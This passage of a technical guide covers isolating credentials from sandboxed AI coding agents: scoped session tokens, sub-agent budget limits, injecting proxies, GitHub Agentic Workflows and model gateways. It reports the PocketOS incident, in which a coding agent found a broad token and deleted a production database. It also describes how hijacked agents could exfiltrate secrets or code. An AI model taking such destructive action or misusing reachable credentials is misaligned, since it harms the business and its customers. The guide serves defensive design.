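Customers who buy the service through a cloud platform get different credentials. On Amazon's platform, the worker can use a managed policy made for self-hosted environments. On Google's, the customer grants the worker a role called `claude.user` on the project. Anthropic states that the role includes every permission a worker needs. Its general name suggests that it also includes others, so an operator should read the role's permissions before assuming that it grants only what a worker needs.

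### Work orders and session tokens in Claude Code

Claude Code's self-hosted environments divide authority further. They let an organisation run Claude Code sessions on its own machines, through workers that Anthropic calls runners. Five credentials are involved:

| Credential | Holder | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Environment secret | The launcher, or every runner machine in a fixed fleet | Registering runners and picking up any queued session |
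| Work order | One new runner | Registering that runner once |
| Runner token | A registered runner | Probably claiming and reporting work as that runner |
| Session token | The processes of one session | Identifying that session to Anthropic and to the customer's services |
| Inference token | The Claude Code process in one session | Model calls and file uploads |

In a fixed fleet, the operator starts several runners and leaves them running. Each machine needs the environment secret, and Anthropic warns that any session's code can read the file that holds it. This is serious because the secret works for every session queued on the environment, and any member of the organisation can send a session there. A member with no access to a colleague's work could therefore start a session whose code reads the secret, then use the secret to pick up the colleague's next session.

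To keep users separate, a runner locks to the owner of the first session it claims and serves only that owner until it exits, according to Anthropic. This protects files on a legitimate runner, but it would not stop a thief from registering a new runner with the stolen secret and waiting for a different owner's session. The safeguard also treats all sessions that one Claude Tag agent starts from a Slack channel as having the same owner, whoever wrote the messages.

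The alternative is to start a runner for each session. A launcher (Anthropic calls it an orchestrator) keeps the environment secret on a machine that never runs user code. When a session is waiting, the launcher receives a work order and passes it to a new runner. Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* describes the work order as a single-use token that registers one runner and then expires, so it has already been used by the time agent code runs.

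An operator can request standby runners to save start-up time. Their work orders don't name a session, so each runner takes whatever is waiting in the queue, as a runner in a fixed fleet does. Each runner still registers only once, so a stolen order should be useless after it has been used.

The session token is kept in an environment variable so that agent code can always read it. A script can present it to one of the organisation's internal services, for example to fetch a package. The token's claims, which are signed statements inside it, identify the session and usually the user who created it. Anthropic's *Verify session identity in self-hosted environments* points out that the claims cannot show which process is presenting the token, since any tool in the session can read it. A service should therefore grant only what one coding session needs, even if the user has far wider rights.

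The service that receives the session token must check several claims, and two are easy to get wrong. The audience claim always includes Anthropic's own API, so the service has to look for the customer's environment ID instead. The same keys also sign environment secrets, runner tokens and work orders, so the service must check the role claim to avoid mistaking one of those for a session token. Anthropic supplies a command that decodes the token inside the session, but it checks only the signature and expiry time, so a script that uses it to grant access must compare the other claims itself.

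Agent code may also be able to reach the runner token. Anthropic states that a session's processes run under the same user account as the runner but does not describe where the runner keeps its token, so an operator should assume that agent code can get it. Exposing the token would do little harm if the runner serves one session and exits, but more if it serves several sessions at once.

### Sub-agents without a control-plane token

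The table for the example company denies the session token any power to create sessions. An agent may still have good reason to start others, for instance to search several parts of a large program at once. It can do so by asking the service, which holds the necessary authority and applies limits the agent cannot change:

1. The harness includes a "start sub-agent" tool among those the model can call.
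2. The model calls the tool with a task and a list of the tools the sub-agent needs. The harness is outside the sandbox and already knows which session the call belongs to, so the agent presents no token.
3. The service checks the parent's limits on depth, number and spending.
4. The service creates the sub-agent's session and mints a child token for it. It delivers that token to the sub-agent's sandbox and never to the parent.
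5. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness gives its answer to the parent as the result of the tool call.

Claude Managed Agents appears to work similarly. An agent in a multi-agent session sends tasks to other agents, which run as separate threads of the same session, and the service logs each new thread. An agent can also start workflow runs, which pause when the session reaches its budget. All of this happens within one session, so the agent presumably needs no API token for it, though Anthropic does not describe it that way.

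The central limit is that a child must never have more authority than its parent. Let *P*<sub>t</sub> be the set of pairs (operation, object) that token *t* permits. The service may mint child *c* from parent *p* only if

*P*<sub>c</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>p</sub>

If every step obeys this rule, no descendant can do anything the first agent could not. But the child has to return results for its own session, which did not exist when the service issued the parent's token. The rule would forbid this if the parent's token covered only the parent's session. The service can solve the problem by having each token cover a session and all its descendants, so that the sessions covered by the child's token are always among those covered by the parent's.

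Under the subset rule, a parent can still give a sub-agent all of its own permissions, so the rule alone does not ensure least privilege. For example, a sub-agent that only searches code should not receive the parent's permission to change code.

Numbers also need a limit. If each agent may start *k* sub-agents and the chain may go *D* levels below the first agent, the family can contain 1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … + *k*<sup>D</sup> agents. With three sub-agents each and two levels, that is 13. Suppose the company allows 20 dollars for a session. If every sub-agent got a fresh allowance of the same size, one hijacked session could spend 260 dollars. The children should therefore draw on the parent's allowance:

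```python
def start_child(parent, wanted, budget):
    if parent.depth >= 2 or parent.children >= 3:
        raise PermissionError("sub-agent limit reached")
    if not 0 < budget <= parent.unspent:
        raise PermissionError("budget not available")
    parent.children += 1
    parent.unspent -= budget
    return new_token(
        operations=wanted & parent.operations,
        depth=parent.depth + 1,
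        unspent=budget,
        expires=parent.expires,
        family=new_branch(parent.family),
    )
```

The operator `&` keeps only the permissions that appear in both sets. The lower bound on the budget prevents a negative amount from increasing the parent's balance. The server has to run the function inside a database transaction, or two requests that arrive together could both spend the same money.

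Stopping an agent should also stop its descendants. Anthropic notes that interrupting an agent in its service does not end any workflow runs. That may suit a user who only wants to redirect the agent, but an operator dealing with a hijacked session needs an operation that stops the agent and all its descendants.

### Token exchange and macaroons

The company could mint child tokens in its own format, as the code does, or use an existing format. OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) suits a service that issues every token centrally. A program sends the authorisation server a token representing the party whose authority it wants to use, and optionally a second token for the party that will act. It also names the scope and audience it wants, and the server returns a new token. The protocol doesn't require the new scope to be a subset of the old one, so the server has to enforce that through its own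 policy.

The standard defines a common way to record delegation. The new token can contain an "act" claim that identifies the acting party, and each "act" claim can contain another for an earlier party. Anthropic uses this format in Claude Code's session tokens. The token's subject is the session. The outermost "act" claim identifies the user who created the session, the next identifies the runner, the next identifies the environment, and the innermost identifies whoever created the environment secret. An investigator who finds a suspicious request can trace it from the session back to the person who set up the machines.

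Anthropic's order may confuse a developer who knows the standard. Usually, the subject is the user whose authority is being used, and the outermost "act" claim names the program currently acting for that user. A service that receives tokens from several issuers should not assume they all fill in the chain the same way. The chain only records who was involved, so the service still has to decide what to allow.

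Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, build the subset rule into the token. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Each caveat changes the signature:

```python
import hashlib, hmac

def sign(key, text):
    return hmac.new(key, text.encode(), hashlib.sha256).digest()

sig = sign(root_key, "session-1042")         # by the service
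sig = sign(sig, "operation = tool.return")   # by the service
sig = sign(sig, "time < 2026-10-07T15:00Z")  # by any holder
```

Anyone who has the token can add a caveat, because the old signature serves as the key for the new one. Removing a caveat would require the earlier signature, which nobody can derive from the later one. The service knows the root key, so it can recompute the signatures, compare the result with the token's signature and check that every caveat holds. It must also reject any caveat it doesn't understand, since ignoring one would give the token more authority.

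This lets an agent narrow its own token for a sub-agent without contacting the service, which is a disadvantage for the example company because the service would have no record of how many narrowed copies existed. A caveat of "at most 5 dollars" on each of a hundred copies would permit 500 dollars in total unless the service also kept a shared account for the family. If parent and child use the same sandbox, the child can read the parent's wider token. Any service that verifies an ordinary macaroon needs its root key, which would also let it create new ones. Anthropic's signed session tokens avoid this problem because a customer's services need only the public keys to check them.

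Central minting is simpler here because the company's harness already receives every request for a sub-agent. Macaroons make more sense where the holder of a token must delegate part of its authority but cannot contact the issuer.

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent using an over-broad token deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses. The agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to 24 April and describes an agent in the code editor Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

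PocketOS rented its infrastructure from the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived API token on the user's machine and sent one request to delete a storage volume. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API carried it out at once. The same request made the backups appear unavailable.

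The token had access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token could be restricted to one environment. If the token on that machine had covered only staging, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The agent could still have damaged the staging environment.

PocketOS and Railway placed the blame differently. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Crane, the chief executive of PocketOS, complained that Railway's command-line tokens carry blanket permissions and that its API doesn't ask for confirmation before a deletion. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, but he concedes that the easiest route through Railway's product produced a token with more access than the work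 required, so the two accounts are close on that point. Users will often not use a narrow scope if they have to look for it.

Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway recovered the data. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well. The token was for hosting and could not launch agents, but the lesson about scope still applies. A control-plane token might have made recovery harder, because agents started with it could have kept acting after someone noticed the first mistake.

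### Anthropic's objection to narrow scopes

Anthropic's engineers objected that choosing a narrow scope means guessing what a model cannot do with it. The PocketOS case tests only part of that objection, because the agent did nothing clever with its token. A narrower token would probably have stopped it. A server that rejects deletion requests would also reject them from a more capable model, unless the server has a flaw.

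The objection has force for the remaining operations, because someone has to judge them harmless and that judgement can be wrong. For example, the environment key in Claude Managed Agents carries the seemingly harmless permission to "submit results". A tool result is text that another agent will read, so a hijacked agent with that key might be able to send instructions to agents in other users' sessions. A designer who considered only what the key can create or delete would miss this risk.

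A token may enter the sandbox if the agent can already use its ordinary tools to bring about every operation the token permits. Choosing scopes this way depends much less on guessing what a model can do. The example company's session token passes because it lets agent code return results for its own session, and code in the sandbox already determines those results and can falsify them. A pool-wide worker key fails because it reaches sessions the agent can't otherwise access. OpenAI's environment key passes only if it cannot connect another session's sandbox, which OpenAI's instructions leave unclear. Claude Code's inference token is borderline because it lets code call the model without going through the harness.

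Anthropic's own products use scopes heavily. Even in the hosted design that prompted the objection, the proxy that calls outside tools for an agent identifies the session by a token tied to that session. The engineers' argument is best read as a warning against relying on scope alone to protect a powerful token that agent code can reach. They support it with reasoning about their design and give no measurements of what models do with limited tokens.

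Scoping is still worth the effort as a second layer, because ordinary mistakes can defeat the first. A customer might follow a set-up guide that copies the queue's key into every sandbox, or a developer might leave a token on a laptop and forget about it. The potential loss then depends on the token's scope. For the example company, a leaked session token would expose one session and at most 20 dollars, whereas the original token exposed every session and the rest of the month's 50,000 dollars.

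Splitting the API's authority adds maintenance work. The company now has an application token for each of three programs, worker keys, an observer's token, an administrator's token and 200 new session tokens a day. The service can issue the session tokens automatically, but the others need owners, and someone has to update the table whenever the API gains an operation. If that person is slow, developers will get refusals they cannot fix and will be tempted to borrow the administrator's token. The company should therefore make a correctly scoped token at least as easy to get as a broad one.

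## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox with an injecting proxy

With the API's authority divided, the session token is the only credential left in the example company's containers. But the bug fixer also has to read GitHub issues and push its changes to a repository, and both require a token for the company's GitHub account. Copying that token into the container would repeat the original mistake with a different secret, so the company gives it to a credential-injecting proxy instead.

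### One request, step by step

Suppose that an agent working on the repository `example-co/billing` wants a list of open issues.

1. A program in the sandbox sends the request with no credential or with a placeholder. Many command-line tools refuse to start without a key, so a placeholder is often necessary. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, gives GitHub's command-line tool the token "dummy" to get past its local check. Docker's *Credentials* describes sandboxes where the variable holds a value such as `proxy-managed`.
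2. The proxy works out which session sent the request. It cannot rely on a session number that agent code supplies, so each sandbox needs its own connection to the proxy or a token that proves its identity. Researchers at Pluto Security looked inside a sandbox of Claude Managed Agents and found that it identifies itself to Anthropic's proxy with a container ID and a signed token. The token lists the allowed hosts and expires four hours after issue.
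3. The proxy compares the destination, method and path with the session's rules, and refuses anything they do not cover.
4. It fetches the real credential and writes it into the request, replacing any placeholder.
5. It forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
6. It removes any copy of the credential from the reply and returns the rest to the sandbox.

The core of such a proxy is short:

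```python
def handle(request, session):
    request.path = normalise(request.path)
    rule = session.find_rule(request.method, request.host, request.path)
    if rule is None:
        return refuse(request, status=403)

    secret = vault.fetch(rule.credential)
    request.headers["Authorization"] = "Bearer " + secret

    reply = send_over_tls(rule.host, request, follow_redirects=False)
    return redact(reply, secret)
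```

The proxy simplifies the path before checking it and forwards the simplified version, because a path containing `..` could otherwise pass the check and then resolve to a different path on the server. It connects to the host in the rule, so agent code cannot get one host approved and have the secret sent to another. It overwrites any authorisation header the sandbox supplies. It returns redirects to the program instead of following them, so a request to the new address must pass the same checks.

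ZenML's *Credential Proxy*, a tutorial from a workflow software company, demonstrates this. The agent sends an ordinary web request to a private wiki from a worker that has no wiki token. The proxy's log shows that the proxy added an `Authorization` header, and the wiki's log shows that the wiki received a bearer token and replied successfully.

In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the sandbox's rules allow GET requests to GitHub's API, which read data, and block PUT, POST and DELETE requests, which change it. When Claude Code tries to write a file to a repository, the proxy denies the request and logs its method and path. Claude Code can tell from the log that the network policy blocked the request, not the token's permissions. A clear refusal probably makes an agent less likely to look for another credential.

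Rules based on the HTTP method suit an API like that one, but not every protocol uses different methods for reading and writing. Git uses POST for both fetching and pushing over HTTP, so a proxy has to distinguish them by path. The branch name is in the body of a push request, so the proxy has to parse Git's format to enforce a rule about branches. GitHub also offers an API that uses the query language GraphQL and accepts every operation at a single path. A proxy that can't parse the queries should block that path.

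### What encrypted traffic requires

The example is simple because ZenML's wiki accepts unencrypted requests, but most real services require HTTPS. To reach an HTTPS service through an ordinary proxy, a program first sends the proxy a request to open a tunnel to a named host. The proxy then forwards encrypted data through the tunnel. It can allow or block the host, but it cannot read the request's path or add a header.

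An operator can avoid this by giving the program a plain-HTTP address for the proxy instead of the service's address. The program sends its request unencrypted over a connection that stays within the machine or a private network, and the proxy makes the HTTPS connection to the service. Claude Code supports this for model calls through the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting. The approach works only for programs that let the operator change the server's address.

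For everything else, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The program's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads and changes the request, then sends it to the service over a second encrypted connection. The program would normally reject the proxy because it does not have the service's certificate. The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority to sign certificates for the proxy, and adds the authority's public certificate to the sandbox's trusted certificates. The authority's private key must stay outside the sandbox. Anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the authority, so the company should never install the authority's certificate on employees' laptops.

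The traffic must also reach the proxy. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment notes that curl, pip, npm and git use the usual proxy variables, but Node.js's `fetch()` ignores them by default. Pluto Security found the same proxy address repeated in ten environment variables, and again in Java's format, so that as many programs as possible would use it. An operator can instead redirect outgoing connections at the network level, so that programs need no proxy setting, though they must still trust the proxy's certificate.

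The proxy should be the sandbox's only route to the network, however traffic is directed to it. Anthropic's guide describes a container with networking disabled and a single socket connected to a proxy on the host. A tool that ignores its proxy settings then fails to connect instead of bypassing the proxy.

Some operators use a proxy that only checks host names, without decrypting traffic. This is simpler, but the proxy has to rely on the host name that the sandbox supplies. Anthropic warns that code might use domain fronting, in which the visible part of a connection names an allowed site and the encrypted part requests a different site on the same hosting network. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names.

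### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub applies these ideas to a whole job. Its Agentic Workflows run coding agents on GitHub Actions, for tasks such as correcting documentation or adding tests. Each job has a virtual machine, which GitHub divides into containers:

| Container | Purpose | Credentials inside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the coding agent and its commands | None |
| Firewall | Passes web traffic to allowed domains only | None needed |
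| Model-API proxy | Forwards model calls | The token for the model provider |
| Tool gateway | Starts tool servers in containers of their own and passes calls to them | The tool servers' credentials |

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall whose setup process redirects all of the agent's web traffic to Squid, a filtering program. The process gives up its power to change those network rules before it launches the agent. Calls to the tool gateway also pass through the firewall, so the workflow must list the gateway's address among the allowed domains. To read an issue, the agent calls the gateway, which passes the call to a GitHub tool server that holds the GitHub token. This server offers read operations such as listing commits, and the gateway blocks operations the workflow's author has not listed.

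The gateway starts tool servers through Docker's control socket, which gives it effective control over the virtual machine. GitHub therefore counts it among the components the design has to trust, along with the firewall and the model-API proxy. GitHub warns that the proxy does not distinguish the agent from other code in its container, so any program there can make model calls through it. The proxy prevents theft of the token but does not limit spending, which requires a model gateway.

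A coding agent's container has to exclude secrets but still provide compilers, interpreters and project files. Installing all of these again inside the container would have duplicated set-up work and required allowing access to more domains, so GitHub shares the virtual machine's own files with the agent instead. GitHub's engineering article describes mounting the whole file system read-only at `/host`, then covering selected paths with empty in-memory directories to hide sensitive files. The agent starts in a "chroot jail", so it sees `/host` as the root of the file system.

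GitHub's reference documentation describes the sharing differently, with a subset of system directories read-only and the home directory and `/tmp` readable and writable. The design may have changed since the article, or one of the descriptions may be simplified. The difference matters because many tools store credentials in the home directory. If a workflow runs other set-up steps before the agent starts, its author should check that none of them leaves a token there.

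Because an agent can do harm without secrets, GitHub also withholds the ability to write. While the agent runs, its job has read-only permissions. A request to open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code, goes to a component called Safe Outputs, which saves it as a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet. After the agent exits, these steps follow:

1. A redaction step searches the saved files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks them.
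2. A separate job gives the files to another AI model, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious changes and policy violations. This job cannot write to the repository, and the workflow stops if it finds a threat.
3. Fixed filters check that the workflow's author allowed each kind of write, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove unwanted content such as web addresses.
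4. A new job makes each approved change with only the permission it requires. The job that adds a comment can write to issues but cannot change code.

The fixed filters are the most dependable of these checks. A hijacked agent's text might also deceive the reviewing model, though at worst the model would approve something the filters still limit. Exact matching misses a secret that is encoded or split in two. GitHub describes the design but doesn't report how often these checks stop real attacks.

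In public repositories, GitHub's tool gateway also removes content from anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator by default, before it reaches the model. This is a strong measure against prompt injection, but it prevents an agent from answering strangers' reports unless the author relaxes the setting. Holding back writes also prevents an agent from watching the tests that its own pull request triggers and correcting the mistakes in the same run.

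### Anthropic's two patterns, and where the Git token is

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic either bundles access with a resource, as it does for Git repositories, or keeps credentials in a vault and has a proxy use them when the agent calls a tool.

For Git, the customer supplies a GitHub token when creating the session. The service clones the repository before the agent starts, and `git pull` and `git push` then work from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers write that they use the token for the clone and "wire it into the local git remote". A remote is the address Git fetches from and pushes to, and Git stores it in a plaintext file, `.git/config`. If that description is literal, the token is in a file that agent code can open. Sufy, a sandbox provider, removes tokens from that file after cloning and warns that a token left there leaks whenever someone copies or uploads the repository.

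But the same article says the tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, and other descriptions support that. *Managed Agents*, apparently a copy of reference material that Anthropic wrote for Claude, says that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request leaves the sandbox. The engineers' phrase would fit this if the remote's address pointed to the proxy. *Accessing GitHub*, Anthropic's current customer documentation, says that the token is used for cloning and pushing and that the API never returns it, but doesn't say where the token is kept.

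The evidence is clearer for Claude Code on the web, another Anthropic product. According to Anthropic's documentation, in environments the company hosts, GitHub credentials never enter the session's virtual machine, and a proxy attaches them. Git in the sandbox logs in to this proxy with a custom credential with limited scope, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the operation, for example that a push goes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token.

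Managed Agents therefore probably uses a proxy for Git as well, but a customer with a sensitive repository should confirm this by running a trial session with a token for an empty repository and checking whether the token appears in the remote's address or Git's configuration. Limiting the token is worthwhile either way. *Accessing GitHub* lists `repo` as the required scope, which in GitHub's older style of token covers every private repository the user can access. *Managed Agents* lists permissions for GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens, which can be restricted to one repository and to read-only access. An agent that only reads a public repository needs no token.

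Customers who run their own sandboxes can't rely on either approach, because Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* leaves repository access to them, but they can buy a sandbox that comes with the proxy. According to Anthropic's announcement of self-hosted sandboxes, Vercel's firewall adds credentials at the network boundary, and Cloudflare offers a similar service.

The vault pattern covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The customer stores each user's credentials in a vault and names the vault when creating a session. When the agent calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token tied to the session. The proxy looks up the credential that matches the tool server's address and uses it to make the call. Even the harness never receives the credential, and the API never returns stored secrets. Anthropic can also renew expiring login tokens for the customer.

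Vault credentials apply to every thread in a session with several agents. A sub-agent can use a credential if its own definition lists the matching tool server, so an operator who wants to limit a sub-agent's access must leave the server out of that definition.

### Vault environment variables contain placeholders

Vaults can also supply credentials as environment variables, for command-line programs that expect a key there. A process environment is a poor place for a secret, but Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* states that the sandbox receives an opaque placeholder and that the service substitutes the real value when a request leaves. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says the same, although its remark that agents "access secrets like API keys as environment variables" could suggest that the variables contain the real keys.

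The customer chooses which hosts may receive the real value and which parts of the request the service searches for the placeholder. A credential for the note-taking service Notion might be limited to headers in requests to `api.notion.com`. By default, the service searches both the headers and the body. Searching only the headers is safer because agents often build a request's body from material they are working on. If an agent copies the placeholder into a comment or document, the service could replace it with the real key, which would then be stored where other people can read it.

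Where substitution is off, the service sends the placeholder unchanged. So if a third party reports a strange key, usually either the host is missing from the list or the program puts its key in an unexpected place.

Some programs cannot use a placeholder. A program that checks the format of its key at startup may reject it, and one that computes a signature from the key, as Amazon's cloud tools do, will produce an invalid signature. Other programs exchange a stored secret for a temporary token, which comes back into the sandbox unprotected because the proxy only substitutes credentials in outgoing requests. Anthropic advises customers to do the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

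A custom tool avoids all these problems. The agent asks for an operation, and the customer's application carries it out with its own credentials and returns only the result to the sandbox. No proxy has to decrypt anything. But the application also holds the control-plane token, so it should accept only a few fixed operations with checked values, not free-form commands.

### What a proxy cannot prevent

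An injecting proxy can still become a confused deputy, because agent code can use its credential for any request the rules allow. A hijacked bug fixer could push harmful code to a branch it may write to, or copy private text into a public comment. SSH agents, which sign login requests for other programs without revealing the key, have the same limitation. To make permitted requests less dangerous, the company can restrict the bug fixer to one repository and to new branches, require a person to approve changes to the main branch, cap the number of writes per session, and hold writes back for checking, as GitHub does. The real token should also have narrow permissions, so that a mistake in the proxy's rules exposes less.

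An allowed destination may also return the credential. Some services have debugging pages that repeat the headers they received, and an error message may quote a rejected key. A proxy can search replies for the secret, as the code above does, but it has to decompress them first and will miss an altered copy. Allowing only the paths the agent needs is more reliable and excludes debugging pages. Replies from login paths contain new tokens the proxy doesn't yet have, so the proxy should block those paths and obtain the tokens itself.

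Domain rules can be too broad. Many hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so if a rule covers every subdomain, the proxy may send the real credential to a site an attacker controls. Listing exact host names prevents this. Anthropic's API also accepts "unrestricted" for a vault credential. Anthropic notes that the environment's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go.

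Restricting requests to an exact host name is not always enough, since an attacker can have an account on the same service. If the company allows `api.github.com`, a hijacked agent might send the company's code to the attacker's repository, using a key that came with the malicious instructions. The proxy can prevent this by replacing that key in the authorisation header with the company's own credential. The agent could still use the company's credential to write to a public place in the attacker's account, so the rules should also require the company's account in the URL path. Vault rules in Managed Agents work by host, so a customer who needs account-level rules has to add a proxy or use a custom tool.

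### The costs

The proxy is another service for the company to run, and someone has to maintain its rules, renew its certificates and update it when an outside API changes. If the proxy stops, every agent that needs an outside system stops too, and requests must not go through unchecked while it is down. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also log the contents, so customer data can build up in its logs unless the operator limits what they record.

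The proxy probably adds little delay. Listen Labs, a company that runs agents in sandboxes, estimates that an additional network request takes about 100 milliseconds. The company gave this figure as a reason not to move its agent's main loop out of the sandbox, so the figure is only a rough guide here and is probably too high for a proxy on the same machine. At that rate, a session with 300 outside requests would take 30 seconds longer, which is about 1 percent of the example company's average session length of 45 minutes.

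Incompatible tools may cause more trouble, since each incompatibility takes time to diagnose. Some tools sign their requests or ignore proxy settings. Others accept only the service's genuine certificate, or keep their own list of trusted certificates, which the operator has to update separately.

Central storage keeps secrets from being spread among agents, which Anthropic fairly counts as an advantage. Its most serious drawback is that an attacker who takes over the proxy gets all of them, possibly along with the certificate authority's key. The company could reduce this risk by running a separate proxy for each of its three applications and letting each proxy fetch only the credentials its current sessions need. No proxy should share a machine account with agent code or run plug-ins that agents can change.

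### When a token in the sandbox is reasonable

The sandbox usually has to hold some credential, such as the session token or a token that identifies the sandbox to the proxy. Both are acceptable because they don't let agent code do anything it couldn't already do with its ordinary tools. Anthropic still tells customers to keep a session's secret out of images, shared volumes and logs.

The same reasoning can justify putting a token for an outside service in the sandbox when a proxy would be awkward. Suppose the documentation writer has to read files from Amazon's cloud storage with a tool that signs its own requests. A proxy could sign them instead, but that requires special support. The company could give the sandbox a temporary credential that grants read access to one folder and expires after an hour, about 15 minutes after an average session ends. If the folder contains only that session's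 files, a thief gains little beyond what the hijacked agent had already read.

A token with write access needs more caution, because a thief can use it from another machine, where the proxy's rules and limits don't apply. A one-hour token that can push to a single test repository may be acceptable in the sandbox. A token that can deploy to production should stay behind the proxy however soon it expires, since an attacker can do the damage with one request.

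## Keeping model-provider keys separate from control-plane tokens

GitHub's model-API proxy keeps the provider's token away from the agent but does not limit what the agent spends. The example company has the same gap, because the only spending limit on any of its sessions is the provider key's monthly limit of $50,000. To close the gap, the company has to manage the provider key separately from its control-plane tokens.

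### How the two secrets differ

| | Control-plane token | Model-provider key |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's own service | The model provider |
| Purpose | Starting, steering and reading agents | Paying for model calls |
| Form the server keeps | A hash | A usable copy |
| Damage when stolen | Access to sessions and records, and new agents | Spending up to the limit, plus anything else the provider lets the key do |
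| Replacement | The company issues a new token to one application at a time | Someone creates a new key with the provider, installs it on the server and deletes the old one |

A thief with only the provider key cannot read the company's sessions, because they are stored on the company's own server. But the thief can use up the budget and send requests under the company's account, and the company may have to answer for any that break the provider's rules.

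Application tokens and the provider key rotate on different schedules because they have different holders. Each application token has its own owner, who has to install the replacement, so the company would probably rotate these tokens one by one. Only the server holds the provider key, so the company can rotate it often without involving any application.

In some designs, the application sends its model-provider key to the orchestration service, which uses it both to authenticate the application and to pay for the session. This is convenient because the service needs no provider key of its own and the provider's bill shows what each application spent. But the service has to hold each application's key in usable form while that application's sessions run, and a log that records request headers captures a key that grants both control-plane and model-provider access. If the key leaks, blocking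 the thief's access to the company's sessions also cuts off the model calls that the company's running agents need.

### An inference-only key at OpenAI

With a hosted service, one company grants permission both to call models and to manage agents. The application key that OpenAI describes for its Agents API can manage sessions and also call models directly. OpenAI's instructions don't describe a way to start sessions with a key that lacks permission to call models. A program that only calls models doesn't need permission to start agents, so its key can leave that permission out.

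OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* shows how to create such a key. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person, and Terraform is a tool that sets up cloud resources from configuration files. The administrator takes these steps:

1. Create a service account in a project, with no default role. At this point it can do nothing.
2. Define a custom role whose only permission is `api.responses.write`, which allows model calls, and assign it to a group that contains the service account.
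3. Create a key for the account through OpenAI's Administration API, and limit the key to the same permission.

A request succeeds only if both the key and the account's role permit it. The repetition in step 3 is useful because OpenAI combines the permissions of all the roles an account holds. If a colleague later adds the service account to a second group, its combined permissions may then include agent sessions, but the key's limit still blocks them.

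The administrator should set that limit through the API. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a key that belongs to a user gets full permissions by default, and the dashboard shows no permission controls when someone creates a service account key. A trial call is also worthwhile. In the forum thread *Missing scopes*, a user reports that a restricted key with write access to the same endpoint failed because it lacked `model.request`, a permission the dashboard did not offer.

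The company should put this service account in its own project, separate from any project that uses OpenAI's hosted agents. The service account's project then has its own files and spending limit.

### Claude API keys can start agents

Anthropic's API keys have no equivalent restriction. Anthropic offers personal keys (which act as a user), service account keys, and an older type that belongs to a workspace, Anthropic's counterpart of a project. An administrator can confine a key to one workspace but not to particular operations within it. Anthropic's *WIF reference* lists model calls, stored files, and Claude Managed Agents with their sessions among the resources and operations a workspace key can reach.

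This affects even customers that have never used Managed Agents. If the example company calls Anthropic's models with an ordinary API key, anyone who steals that key can use it to start agents on Anthropic's servers. The company's controls would not apply to those agents, and its staff might not think to look for them.

Using a separate workspace for model calls reduces the damage a stolen key can do. A thief could still create agents in that workspace but could not read sessions in another. The key must be restricted to the workspace when it is created. An unrestricted personal or service account key works in every workspace its owner can use, and also with Anthropic's Admin API, which manages the organisation's members and keys. An administrator's unrestricted personal key is therefore a poor choice for a harness.

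Anthropic also issues dedicated admin keys. According to its *Create an Admin API key*, those for its developer platform have no selectable scopes, so each one gives full access to almost all administrative operations. OpenAI's admin key, which step 3 above requires, is similarly powerful. Neither belongs on a server that runs sessions, because a thief could use OpenAI's to create new keys and Anthropic's to manage the organisation's members, workspaces and existing keys.

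The division is available to customers who use short-lived tokens or buy Claude through Amazon:

| Credential | Can it call models without managing agents? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI service account key | Yes, with a restricted role and key |
| OpenAI short-lived token | Yes, with the same restricted role |
| Claude API key | No |
| Claude short-lived token | Yes, with the scope `workspace:inference` |
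| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes, with a custom access policy |

Amazon's version has the finest-grained controls, because its access policies name individual actions. But its ready-made policies are broader than their names suggest. AWS's *IAM policies* explains that `AnthropicInferenceAccess`, the narrowest of them that allows model calls, also lets the holder download files and read agents' stored memory. The guide's example of minimal permissions for one workspace is also broad, allowing every action whose name begins with "Get" or "List". A harness that only makes ordinary model calls should need little more than `CreateInference` and `CountTokens`, plus `CallWithBearerToken` if it uses an API key.

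### What a model gateway does

Provider permissions limit what a key can do, but they do not divide one key's budget among 200 sessions. A model gateway can. It is a proxy for model calls that holds the provider key and gives each caller its own limited key. It works like the credential-injecting proxy, with the addition of accounts and prices:

1. When the orchestration service creates a session, it asks the gateway for a key. The request states which models the session may use, how many calls a minute it may make, how much it may spend and when the key expires.
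2. The gateway generates a random key, stores its hash with those limits, and returns the key to the harness.
3. The harness sends each model call to the gateway with the session's key.
4. The gateway looks up the key and refuses the call if the key has expired, the model is not on the list or the session is calling too fast.
5. It works out the most the call could cost and reserves that amount from the session's budget. If too little remains, it refuses the call.
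6. It replaces the session's key with the provider key and forwards the call.
7. When the reply arrives, the gateway reads how many tokens (the small units of text that providers charge for) the call used. It charges the actual cost, releases the rest of the reservation and records the session, model and amount.
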